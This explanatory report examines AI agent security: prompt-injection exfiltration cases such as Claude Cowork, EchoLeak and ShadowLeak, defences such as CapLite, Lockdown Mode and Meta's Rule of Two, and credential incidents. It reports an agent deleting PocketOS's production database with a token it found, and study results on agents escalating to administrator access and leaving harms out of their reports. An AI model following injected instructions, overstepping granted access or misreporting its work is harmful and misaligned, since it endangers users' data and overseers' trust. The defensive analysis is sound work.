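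No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on a second attack benchmark. On separate tests of usefulness, it completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent. This is a much better result than CaMeL's, but the two systems were tested on different tasks. SEAgent's labels are also coarser than CaMeL's, because they describe whole tools and databases rather than individual values. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their authority only when an attacker prompts them to, so their results do not cover overeager agents.

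CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, derives its rules from the tools' technical descriptions. A model that sees only the user's request commits in advance to every action that changes something. Ordinary software then checks that each recipient, amount and web address appears word for word in the request, and asks the user about any that doesn't. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used 17,100 tokens per run, less than a fifth as many as CaMeL. Under attack, it completed 29.0% of tasks, about the same as CaMeL's 27.2% on these models.

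With CapLite, Nora would have to type Marta's address into her request or confirm it when asked. The changed address in the notes would be harmless unless she approved it. But CapLite does not restrict the text of a message, so an injection could still add passages from another client's contract to the email to Marta.

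## Claude Cowork: files that left through an approved address

CaMeL, FIDES and CapLite restrict an agent one tool call at a time. Anthropic mostly takes a blunter approach with Claude, letting it run almost any command inside an environment with very few outside connections. Nobody has to label data or write a policy for each action, and the limit is the same whether an attacker, a careless user or the model's own bad judgement causes the problem. The protection then depends on the few connections that remain. In January 2026, researchers showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send a user's files to a stranger through one of them.

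### What Claude can reach in each environment

Anthropic has built three kinds of environment, each for a different product. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a container, a sealed-off space on Anthropic's servers that has no access to the user's disk and disappears after the session. Claude Code works on the programmer's own computer, where a sandbox built from operating system controls restricts its commands. Cowork originally ran on the user's desktop in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and disk. The virtual machine received only a folder the user chose and Claude's settings folder. The user's passwords and tokens stayed outside it, in the desktop's password store.

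| Environment | Files a misbehaving agent can read | Files it can change | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary container (claude.ai) | Files in the current session | The same files | A short allowlist |
| Sandbox on the user's machine (Claude Code) | Most of the user's files, unless the user blocks them | The project folder | Nothing until the user allows an address |
| Virtual machine (Cowork's original design) | The chosen folder and Claude's settings | The same, if the user allows changes | A short allowlist |

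The table covers only the commands and code that Claude runs. Connectors can extend its reach in all three products.

Anthropic chose each environment partly based on what its users can judge. A programmer can usually tell whether a command is dangerous, but most office workers can't, so Cowork's limit had to work without relying on them to review commands. Instead, the user chooses a folder to share. If Nora shares the one with this quarter's invoices, a hijacked agent can't open the passport scan in the folder next to it. But if she shares the folder that contains all her documents, the virtual machine protects very little of what she cares about.

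Cowork can also attach a folder in one of three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. With read-only access, Claude could add up Nora's invoices but couldn't alter them. The no-delete mode suits a folder where Claude has to save new files, although permission to write usually includes permission to overwrite existing files. None of the modes prevents copying. An approved folder can also contain a shortcut to a file elsewhere, so Cowork must follow the shortcut to the real file before checking whether Claude may open it. Otherwise, the shortcut passes the check and Claude gets a file outside the folder.

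Sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but that figure measures interruptions, not how much harm the sandbox prevents. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox has to limit both file and network access. Without a network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read, and without a file limit, it could alter system files to escape the sandbox and then use the network anyway.

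According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox built into Claude Code restricts only commands. Claude's own file tools and any connectors on the computer run unsandboxed unless the user puts the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

### How the files got out

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded another document with hidden instructions. When the user asked for an analysis of the folder, Claude followed the instructions without Cowork asking for approval at any point. It sent the attacker a loan estimate that contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

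That test used Claude Haiku, a small model. In another test, the much more resistant Opus 4.5 sent customer records out by the same route. Two demonstrations can't show how often such an attack would work, but in both, nothing in the environment stopped it once the model had complied.

Cowork's network filter compared the destination of each request with an allowlist. The list had to include Anthropic's own API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. But Anthropic's customers can also store files through the same API, which puts each file in the account that matches the API key, a secret code sent with the request. The hidden instructions supplied the attacker's key. The filter allowed the request because its destination was on the list. The API then accepted the valid key and stored the file in the attacker's account, since neither it nor the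 filter checked whether that account belonged to the user.

Keeping Nora's credentials out of the virtual machine would not have helped her here, because the attacker didn't need to steal a key. Anyone can get one by opening an Anthropic account.

Anthropic had known of the gap for months. Johann Rehberger found it in claude.ai in October 2025, before Cowork existed. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that it should not have done so. PromptArmor says the flaw was still open when Cowork came out. When Rehberger reported it, the default network setting was "Package managers only", meaning services from which programmers download software, but the first address on its list was Anthropic's API. Users were unlikely to guess from the label that the setting allowed uploads to strangers.

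The October demonstration also makes the claude.ai container look less safe than it does in the table. Anthropic calls the container's blast radius minimal because it has no access to the user's disk. But Claude could search the user's past chats, and it followed hidden instructions to copy the latest one into a file in the container and upload it. Anything Claude can read through another feature can end up in the container, including Nora's mail if she connected it. One upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, enough for thousands of plain-text messages.

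### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic now says that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of capability, because a hijacked agent can use every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as the places Claude could safely talk to. The person who adds an address may have only one of its functions in mind.

Suppose Nora approves a file-transfer site for her agent because a client sends her manuscripts through it. The agent only needs to download files, but the site also accepts uploads, which anyone with the right link can collect. To judge how much approving the site adds to her blast radius, Nora would need to know whether it stores data, who can read that data, and whether it forwards requests to other addresses. Few people know this about the sites they use. Rehberger suspected that other addresses on Claude's default list would allow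 similar leaks.

A service can have functions that its operator did not intend. During security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service they were permitted to use, then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Tying traffic to the session

Anthropic closed the Cowork gap by checking whose credentials a request carries. When a session starts, the virtual machine receives a token for that session. A proxy inside the machine intercepts all traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry this token. The proxy now blocks requests with an attacker's key, even though their destination is still on the allowlist. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, because the fetch could carry data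 out. In October, Rehberger had similarly proposed letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

The check is on the user's side, even though Anthropic runs the API, because an upload from Cowork looks the same to the servers as one from any other customer's program, and both need only a valid key. Only software at the virtual machine can detect that the request came from Nora's session and should carry her session's token.

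The drawback is that the proxy sits in the same machine as the code it checks. Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic lists for the virtual machine, only two would still work if an agent took full control inside it. Cloud sessions, which have since become Cowork's default, are stricter here because all their traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that the sandbox can neither reconfigure nor bypass this proxy.

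The session token makes only one address on the list safe. Each service has its own functions and its own way of identifying accounts, so each needs its own check. Anthropic built one for the web version of Claude Code, which has to send finished code to a hosting service. The sandbox holds only a narrow credential. A proxy outside the sandbox attaches the real token only after confirming that Claude is sending code to the part of the project that the user configured. This is much more restrictive than allowing the hosting service's address, but Anthropic had to write and test software for that one service. Switching off outbound features altogether takes less work, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does this with some of them.

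### When the user pastes the attacker's instructions

The session token would not have helped in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where an employee pasted in a prompt and Claude followed it, sending cloud credentials to an ordinary outside address. The attack succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, all with the same prompt, so the result shows that this prompt worked very reliably but not how often others would.

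Anthropic notes that a human contractor would have followed the same script. A classifier that blocked every transfer of credentials, no matter who asked, might have stopped the attack. But auto mode's classifier uses the user's messages to decide what the user has authorized, and here those messages contained the harmful request.

Either a file limit or a network limit would have been enough, whoever gave the instruction. By default, Claude Code's sandbox applies only the network limit to such files, because its commands can read files outside the project. The user can lift that limit by approving a new address when Claude asks. An employee who trusted the message enough to paste the prompt might well have approved the address too, so blocking access to the credentials folder seems more reliable. Keeping long-lived credentials off the computer would be better still.

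Anthropic's staff then discussed the working prompt on Slack, until someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. An agent might now pick up the prompt and follow it, so the staff added a distinctive marker to the thread to help them notice if one did.

### What Anthropic moved out of the virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls. Nothing outside the machine could grant Claude an exception. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can lead that program to run a command without a sandbox.

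The sealed design was fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork froze, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's real computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. It also moved out local connectors, small programs on the user's computer that link Claude to other software. Some of them had to reach databases and other programs on the computer itself, and connectors inside the virtual machine were hard to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated.

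The virtual machine still restricts any code that Claude runs, and Anthropic says moving the agent loop therefore had minimal security impact. But Claude's built-in tools for reading and writing files now run directly on the user's computer. The virtual machine used to keep these tools to the chosen folder. A permission system in Anthropic's application now does that, so a mistake in the application could expose files that the virtual machine would have kept out of reach. Local connectors have even fewer restrictions, since they run with the same rights as any other program the user starts.

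Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude reads or does. The network allowlist doesn't apply to web search, the tool that fetches web pages, or connectors. If Nora connects her mail and allows Cowork to send messages, a hijacked agent could email the invoices from her chosen folder as attachments, and neither the virtual machine nor the allowlist would prevent this. Protection would have to come from the connector's permissions, the checks on the model, or Nora's approval.

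Cowork's "computer use" feature, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's screen, does not run in a sandbox. Through apps the user approves, Claude can open, change or delete files outside the chosen folder. Cowork normally asks before permanently deleting a file, but it doesn't ask when Claude deletes one through computer use.

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic started running new Cowork tasks for individual subscribers in the cloud, in temporary sandboxes much like the claude.ai container. The tokens in a sandbox expire within hours, and connector tokens never enter it. When Claude needs a local file, it goes through the desktop app, which gives access only to folders the user has connected. Code that escaped from the sandbox would now land on Anthropic's infrastructure instead of Nora's laptop. But any file Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing, so Nora has to consider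 whether her clients' contracts allow that. The data a hijacker could reach may be the same as before.

### What security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches each computer for suspicious activity. EDR software on the real computer can detect Cowork's virtual machine only as a single process and can't inspect its contents, so the security team can't see what Claude does inside. Isolation can therefore limit the files a hijacked agent can reach while giving it longer to work on them.

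Anthropic first offered event logs that administrators could collect afterwards, which it acknowledged isn't live monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, Cowork's activity was also missing from audit logs and compliance exports in June 2026. The exports now include it. Companies can also run their own EDR software inside the virtual machine, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes this as a beta feature that doesn't cover cloud sessions, which run on computers the customer doesn't control.

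Better visibility might not have exposed PromptArmor's attack. Anthropic notes that when an injection gets an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized request. Cowork contacts Anthropic constantly, so a security team would have had to notice that one of those requests used an unfamiliar key. Live monitoring would be more useful against an agent that does something obviously strange, such as searching a whole folder for passwords.

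### Whether standard components held and custom ones failed

Anthropic concludes that the standard parts of its designs held but the parts it built itself failed. The standard parts include gVisor, which separates the claude.ai containers from the server they run on, and the software that runs the virtual machine. Attackers have tested such software for years, whereas Anthropic's allowlist proxy was new. The company therefore advises developers to be wary of custom components.

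Other failures fit this account. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run an attacker's commands before the user had said whether to trust it. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking the user about trust. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* records another flaw in Anthropic's own code. Before starting the virtual machine, Cowork checked that the machine's disk file was present and had the right version label, but not whether someone had altered its contents.

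But the Cowork leak is weaker support than Anthropic suggests for the claim that custom parts fail more often. The proxy correctly checked destinations, as it was designed to do. A well-tested commercial firewall with the same allowlist would also have let the upload through. The mistake was in the rule, and Anthropic fixed it by writing more custom software. It probably had no choice, since no standard component decides which customer's account may receive a file. Custom parts may fail more often partly because they have to make the decisions that are new to agents.

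Anthropic was also reporting on its own incidents, and it chose which ones to describe and which component to blame for each. It published the account in May 2026, before two outside findings that complicate it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July researchers reached files far outside the chosen folder. They combined a flaw in Linux, a standard component, with Cowork's design, which shared the Mac's whole disk with the virtual machine. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that another team removed the network limits from Cowork on Windows.

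The July finding on the Mac fits neither half of Anthropic's conclusion, because the standard component failed and the custom design determined how much that failure exposed. If Cowork had shared only the chosen folder, the same flaw in Linux would have given the agent access to far less.

Anthropic closed the Mac report as "informative" and does not count the Windows finding as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. That objection is reasonable for the Windows attack but applies less well to the Mac, where the researchers needed only a connected folder and one short message to Claude. Anthropic had also initially dismissed Rehberger's report, which described the gap PromptArmor later used to take the loan estimate. Anthropic's own record of which components withstood attack depends on which reports it accepts as failures, so the outside findings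 deserve at least as much weight.

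## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: removing the ways out

Anthropic had to write special software to make one address on Cowork's allowlist safe. OpenAI took a blunter approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off or restricts features through which data could leave a conversation. An attacker can still hijack the model but has far fewer ways to get data out.

### How an image or a link carries data

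When a browser opens a page, it sends the page's full address to the website, and many sites log it. An address can contain almost any text after the site's name. If a hijacked chatbot loads an address that ends with Nora's passport number, whoever runs the site can read the number in the log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that this can happen in the background, when the app loads an image or previews a link.

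Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft responded that May by generally stopping Bing Chat from loading images, while OpenAI showed little interest in a fix.

The best-known case came two years later in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email with instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, it retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions. Its answer included an image whose address contained confidential text, and the app loaded the image without a click.

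Microsoft had defences at each step, but the attack got past all of them. A classifier missed the injection because the email was worded like a normal request to a person, and a filter for outside links didn't recognize the one in the answer. Copilot also had an allowlist of sites that could supply images. Like Cowork's, the allowlist checked only the destination, and one approved destination was a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request.

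Aim Security, the firm that found EchoLeak, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on June 11, so customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

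Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a working product. The thefts were demonstrations, and Rehberger had reported the same kind of leak in 2023. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says a dozen products had already had similar leaks. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a related Copilot flaw from 2026, which Microsoft has also fixed.

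### The check that ChatGPT makes by default

Even without Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT checks an address before loading it automatically. OpenAI keeps an index of public web addresses, built without access to anyone's conversations, and ChatGPT looks for the exact address there. An address that ends with Nora's passport number won't be in the index, so ChatGPT either tries another site or shows her a warning. OpenAI preferred this to a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect visitors elsewhere, and because strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

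The check makes leaks much harder, but ChatGPT still sends live requests to addresses that pass. An attacker who runs several public pages can see which one ChatGPT opened, and that choice can reveal a little information. When an address fails the check, Nora may have to decide for herself whether to heed the warning.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to steal data from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. It also advises developers to limit the damage an attack can do if the model complies, much as a company limits the refunds a customer service worker can give.

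### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode on February 13 for ChatGPT's enterprise, education and healthcare plans. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and self-serve business accounts on June 4. The table is based on OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, as of early December.

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Way out that the change closes |
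|---|---|---|
| Live browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Private text in the address of a page |
| Images from the web | ChatGPT can't retrieve them and may not show images in its answers | Private text in the address of an image, which needs no click |
| Deep Research | Off | Private text in addresses visited during a long search |
| Agent Mode | Off | Forms, messages and purchases on websites |
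| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | The user can't give it network access | Data sent by the code itself |
| Live connectors | Restricted on personal accounts; administrators choose on managed ones | Requests to outside services, and changes that outsiders can see |
| File downloads for analysis | Off, though the user can still upload files | Private text in the address of a file |

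Stored pages prevent the leak because ChatGPT never contacts the website. Suppose an injection tells it to open a page on the attacker's site, with Nora's passport number in the address. ChatGPT looks for that address only among OpenAI's stored copies. Whether or not it finds one, the attacker's server receives no request, so it can't log the number. However, pages may be missing or out of date, and a stored page can still contain an injection.

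Deep Research, which reads many sources and writes a report, had all three parts of the lethal trifecta when users connected it to their email. In an attack called ShadowLeak, an email contained hidden instructions for Deep Research to search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the user's browser and the employer's security software might not have recorded it.

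Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, likes the mode because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also fool. But he infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly prevent a determined attacker from stealing data. This seems fair, since OpenAI itself says the industry hasn't fully addressed the risks of some network features.

### Connected apps

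Connectors are harder to restrict than browsing because people often need them for work. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when either conflicts with its protections. In organization-managed workspaces, the administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available.

OpenAI's advice to administrators depends largely on who can see the result of an action. OpenAI advises against enabling any untrusted app, and against letting even a trusted app make changes that an attacker might see. If Nora shares a calendar with a client, for example, an assistant can reveal another client's secrets in an appointment it adds. Reading data through a trusted app is less likely to leak it, but gives a hijacked assistant more to steal. An administrator who lets ChatGPT read a customer database and write to a public project board has therefore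 given customer data a way out again.

### What remains possible

Lockdown Mode doesn't keep injections out of stored pages or uploaded files. If Nora uploads a contract containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT might leave a penalty clause out of its summary. She could then accept bad terms even though no data had leaked.

The mode also doesn't change memory, conversation sharing or the use of chats for training. Nora can turn the mode off for a single chat. If she does, ChatGPT's memory may bring private details from her locked chats into that chat, which has live web access.

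OpenAI says the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". It names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as the remaining risks. The security firm Check Point got data out through one such flaw, in a feature that previews web pages inside the app. OpenAI fixed it on September 18, before The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) appeared in November.

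Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, points out that previews were not on OpenAI's list of restricted features. Previews arrived in February, the same month as Lockdown Mode. Because the mode restricts particular features, OpenAI has to check whether each new one gives data another way to leave. Blocking all traffic by default would reduce this problem, but the block can have gaps. In March, Check Point Research (2026), in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, described a way for data to leave the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI has since closed that channel.

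Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For that, OpenAI relies partly on "Elevated Risk" labels, which it introduced alongside Lockdown Mode for certain features of ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. A developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label and an explanation of the risks. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it considers that feature safe enough for general use. The labels may help people decide whether to turn a feature on, but they don't reduce what a hijacked agent can reach once it is on.

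### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Lockdown Mode mainly removes one part of the lethal trifecta, outside communication. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a choice of what to remove. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
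- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta adapted the idea from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser. Willison (2025) explains in *Chromium Docs* that the guideline lets code combine at most two of three things: untrusted input, high privilege and a programming language prone to dangerous errors.

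Nora's assistant has all three properties, so to run it unsupervised she would have to remove one of them.

She could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders. It could then answer them and pay their invoices, but new clients would get no reply. An attacker who took over a trusted client's account could still send it mail.

Or she could take away the agent's access to private data. Separate software could pass it one new enquiry and her price list, and let it reply only to the sender. A hijacker might get a silly answer or an unauthorized discount, but not her tax returns. This would work well for enquiries, but not for invoices that the agent has to compare with earlier contracts.

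The third option is to let the assistant read everything but only draft replies, which Nora sends herself. Meta would also let it write to trusted recipients without approval, but a hijacker could then still send one client's contract to another.

Meta's own Muse had all three properties when it handled Robb's listings. His one "always allow" click hardly counts as supervision, though Meta could argue that its automatic checks do.

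### Are two properties safe?

Willison initially welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), because it covers harmful actions as well as leaks. The same article reports on a study of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attackers who adapted their methods beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Models have become more resistant since then, but the result explains why Meta didn't want to rely on filters.

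Willison then objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, even though an agent with only those two properties can still do harm. For example, a hijacked research agent with no access to Nora's files could flood a stranger's website with false bookings. Willison repeated the objection in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*.

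Meta partly answers this by requiring that an agent with this pair of properties have no access to sensitive systems, as in a test environment, so that a hijacking would have no meaningful impact. If the booking system counts as sensitive, the research agent has all three properties and needs supervision. This makes the rule more defensible but harder to use, because a developer has to decide which systems are sensitive before counting the agent's properties. Meta also says the rule addresses only the most serious results of prompt injection and doesn't replace least privilege.

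The rule does little about overeager agents, which can do harm without any untrusted input. Meta lists agents' mistakes among the problems the rule doesn't solve.

Inboxes are also hard to classify. In an annotated copy of *Agents Rule of Two*, a security researcher asks how an agent can separate untrusted spam from private mail when both arrive together. The researcher also asks whether "changing things" includes changing the agent's own notes. It probably should, since an attacker could plant notes that carry the attack into later sessions.

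Meta allows an agent to switch properties during a session. For example, it might browse the internet first and then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before opening private files. In ChatGPT, the user or administrator decides whether to lock a chat, so someone has to remember to do it before private data comes in.

### Who should give up these features

In February, OpenAI said that most users didn't need Lockdown Mode and that it was for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations. OpenAI now describes it more broadly on its help page, as a setting for people and organizations that handle sensitive data. Nora's work with confidential contracts fits that description.

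With the mode on, she could still upload a contract, ask for a draft translation and look up terms in stored pages. But ChatGPT couldn't browse a client's live website, fill in a booking form or run Deep Research. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes doesn't much need the protection. A person who connects mail, files and bank accounts has much more to lose in an attack, but also gives up more by turning the mode on.

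Nora's best compromise is probably to leave Lockdown Mode on and turn it off only for chats that need the live web and contain nothing private. She should also turn memory off, so that ChatGPT doesn't bring her clients' details into those chats.

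## Two credential failures: a deleted database and the Salesloft Drift thefts

Lockdown Mode limits what ChatGPT can do, but it has no effect on a token stored elsewhere, and an ordinary token works for any program that presents it. Tokens were misused in two incidents that did not involve a hijacked agent. In April 2026, a coding agent found a token in a file and used it to delete a company's database. In August 2025, thieves stole the tokens that an AI chat service held for its customers and used them to copy those customers' data.

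### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, an agent was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6.

As founder Jer Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every other operation too. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the production database, which customers were using, along with the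 backups stored in the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway required no confirmation.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway soon recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway restored.

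*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) bases its account on a Reddit post, so it still describes the backups as lost. Its analysis of the permissions is more reliable.

### Why the warning had no effect

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Crane says Cursor's own instructions contained more. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. That is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards. But one rule it quoted banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a command in git, a program for tracking versions of code, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, though most people would have understood that its purpose did.

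A better rule in the prompt might have made the deletion less likely, but it could not have changed what the token allowed. Jarmak argues that an agent's blast radius depends on its credentials, file permissions and network routes, and on which services will act on its requests. A warning in the prompt removes none of these. Railway's server received a valid token and a request to delete a volume, but not the prompt, so it carried out the request as it would have for Crane.

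Crane says that every Railway token had full power and that nothing warned PocketOS of this. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that it also offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the easiest token to create was the broadest. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but they lack the restriction PocketOS needed on which actions it can take there. A token for managing the production system's domains would have had to work in production, where it might still have been able to delete the database.

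PocketOS never meant the agent to have this token, but an agent's blast radius includes any credential it can find.

### What agents do when something breaks

The deletion began with an ordinary error. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such errors lead agents to do something unsafe when no attacker is involved. The researchers ran agents in containers that could simulate seven problems. Four were on the computer, where a file or a piece of software might be missing, or the agent might lack permission to open a file (tested in two ways). The other three were on the web, where a page might be missing or incomplete, or the site might refuse further requests.

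Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5. The others used five more OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. A small pilot used Claude Opus 4.8. These companies have since released newer models.

In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent took at least one action rated medium or high severity. The researchers call this an accidental meltdown. Agents took 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in the runs with errors, compared with 0.41 per 1,000 in 406 successful runs without errors. The first rate is about 160 times the second, but this ratio is very imprecise because the second rate is based on at most three flagged actions. The comparison also excludes error-free runs that went wrong for other reasons. Neither problem seems large enough to explain most of the gap.

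A language model graded the runs. Human experts agreed with 96.5% of its behaviour labels in a sample, but a second model confirmed a meltdown in only 82% of the flagged runs it checked. Discarding the unconfirmed share, 18%, from all the flagged runs would still leave about 53% of runs with a meltdown.

Most of these meltdowns were much milder than deleting a database. They included searching unrelated folders, emailing a website's owner without permission and falsely claiming success. None of the study's 13 categories covers the destruction of data, so the study mainly supports the first half of the PocketOS story, in which a blocked agent looks for another way in.

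In one run similar to that incident, an agent without permission to read a file searched the computer and found that it could run commands as an administrator. It then printed everything in its environment, including the secret it was looking for and the researchers' own OpenAI key.

Across all models, the agents' final reports left out about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours. More reasoning effort didn't make meltdowns rarer. Stopping an agent after an unusual number of steps might prevent some meltdowns, but a preliminary analysis found that it would also stop a lot of useful work. It seems safer to assume that an agent in difficulty will try any credential it can find.

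### Tokens stolen from a chat service

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and some connected it to their email. Drift held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

According to The Hacker News (2025), thieves had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. Resistance to prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because the thieves never had to deceive the chatbot. They sent their requests straight to Salesforce, so restrictions in Drift's software on what the chatbot could look up wouldn't have helped either, and only limits that Salesforce enforced could have stopped them.

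According to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves used the tokens from August 8, or possibly earlier, until at least August 18. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, which ended access by that route, as the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms. The tokens had therefore worked for at least twelve days after the thefts began.

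This revocation didn't cover Drift's email connection. On August 28 Google confirmed that the thieves had also used email tokens on August 9 to read messages in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens, apparently about a week after the others were revoked.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations the thefts might have affected. By early September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The actual number of victims is probably between the two, since companies don't always announce a theft.

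What the thieves got varied widely, as accounts from Cloudflare (2025), Zscaler, Dynatrace, Elastic and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) show.

| Company | What the stolen token was for | Data exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Salesforce, including support cases | Customers' contact details and the text of their support cases, which contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens |
| Zscaler | Salesforce | Names, job titles, business email addresses, phone numbers, locations, licence details and some basic fields from support cases |
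| Dynatrace | Salesforce, without support cases | Names of business contacts and their companies |
| Elastic | One email account | Possibly messages in that account |
| Okta | Salesforce, open only to listed network addresses | None |

Cloudflare, which runs security and network services for websites, published a detailed timeline. The thieves first logged in on the evening of August 12 and listed the kinds of records in the account. The next day they took some customer data from the support cases. They then worked out how the support system operated and counted the cases. On August 17 they bulk-copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the copying job to hide the theft. Cloudflare heard about the theft on August 23, three days after the revocation, and reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

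Google believes the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the stolen text for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Customers sometimes paste these into support requests. If the company that hosts Nora's website had used Drift, a password she once sent to its support desk could have been in the stolen data, although she had never heard of Drift.

### Loss and disclosure

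PocketOS lost its data but no stranger obtained it, while the Drift thieves copied customers' data and left the originals in place. A good backup can almost completely undo a deletion, as it apparently did for PocketOS. It can't undo a theft, and it gives thieves another copy to steal. Cloudflare made its 104 stolen API tokens useless by replacing them, but nobody can do the same for a stolen list of names and phone numbers.

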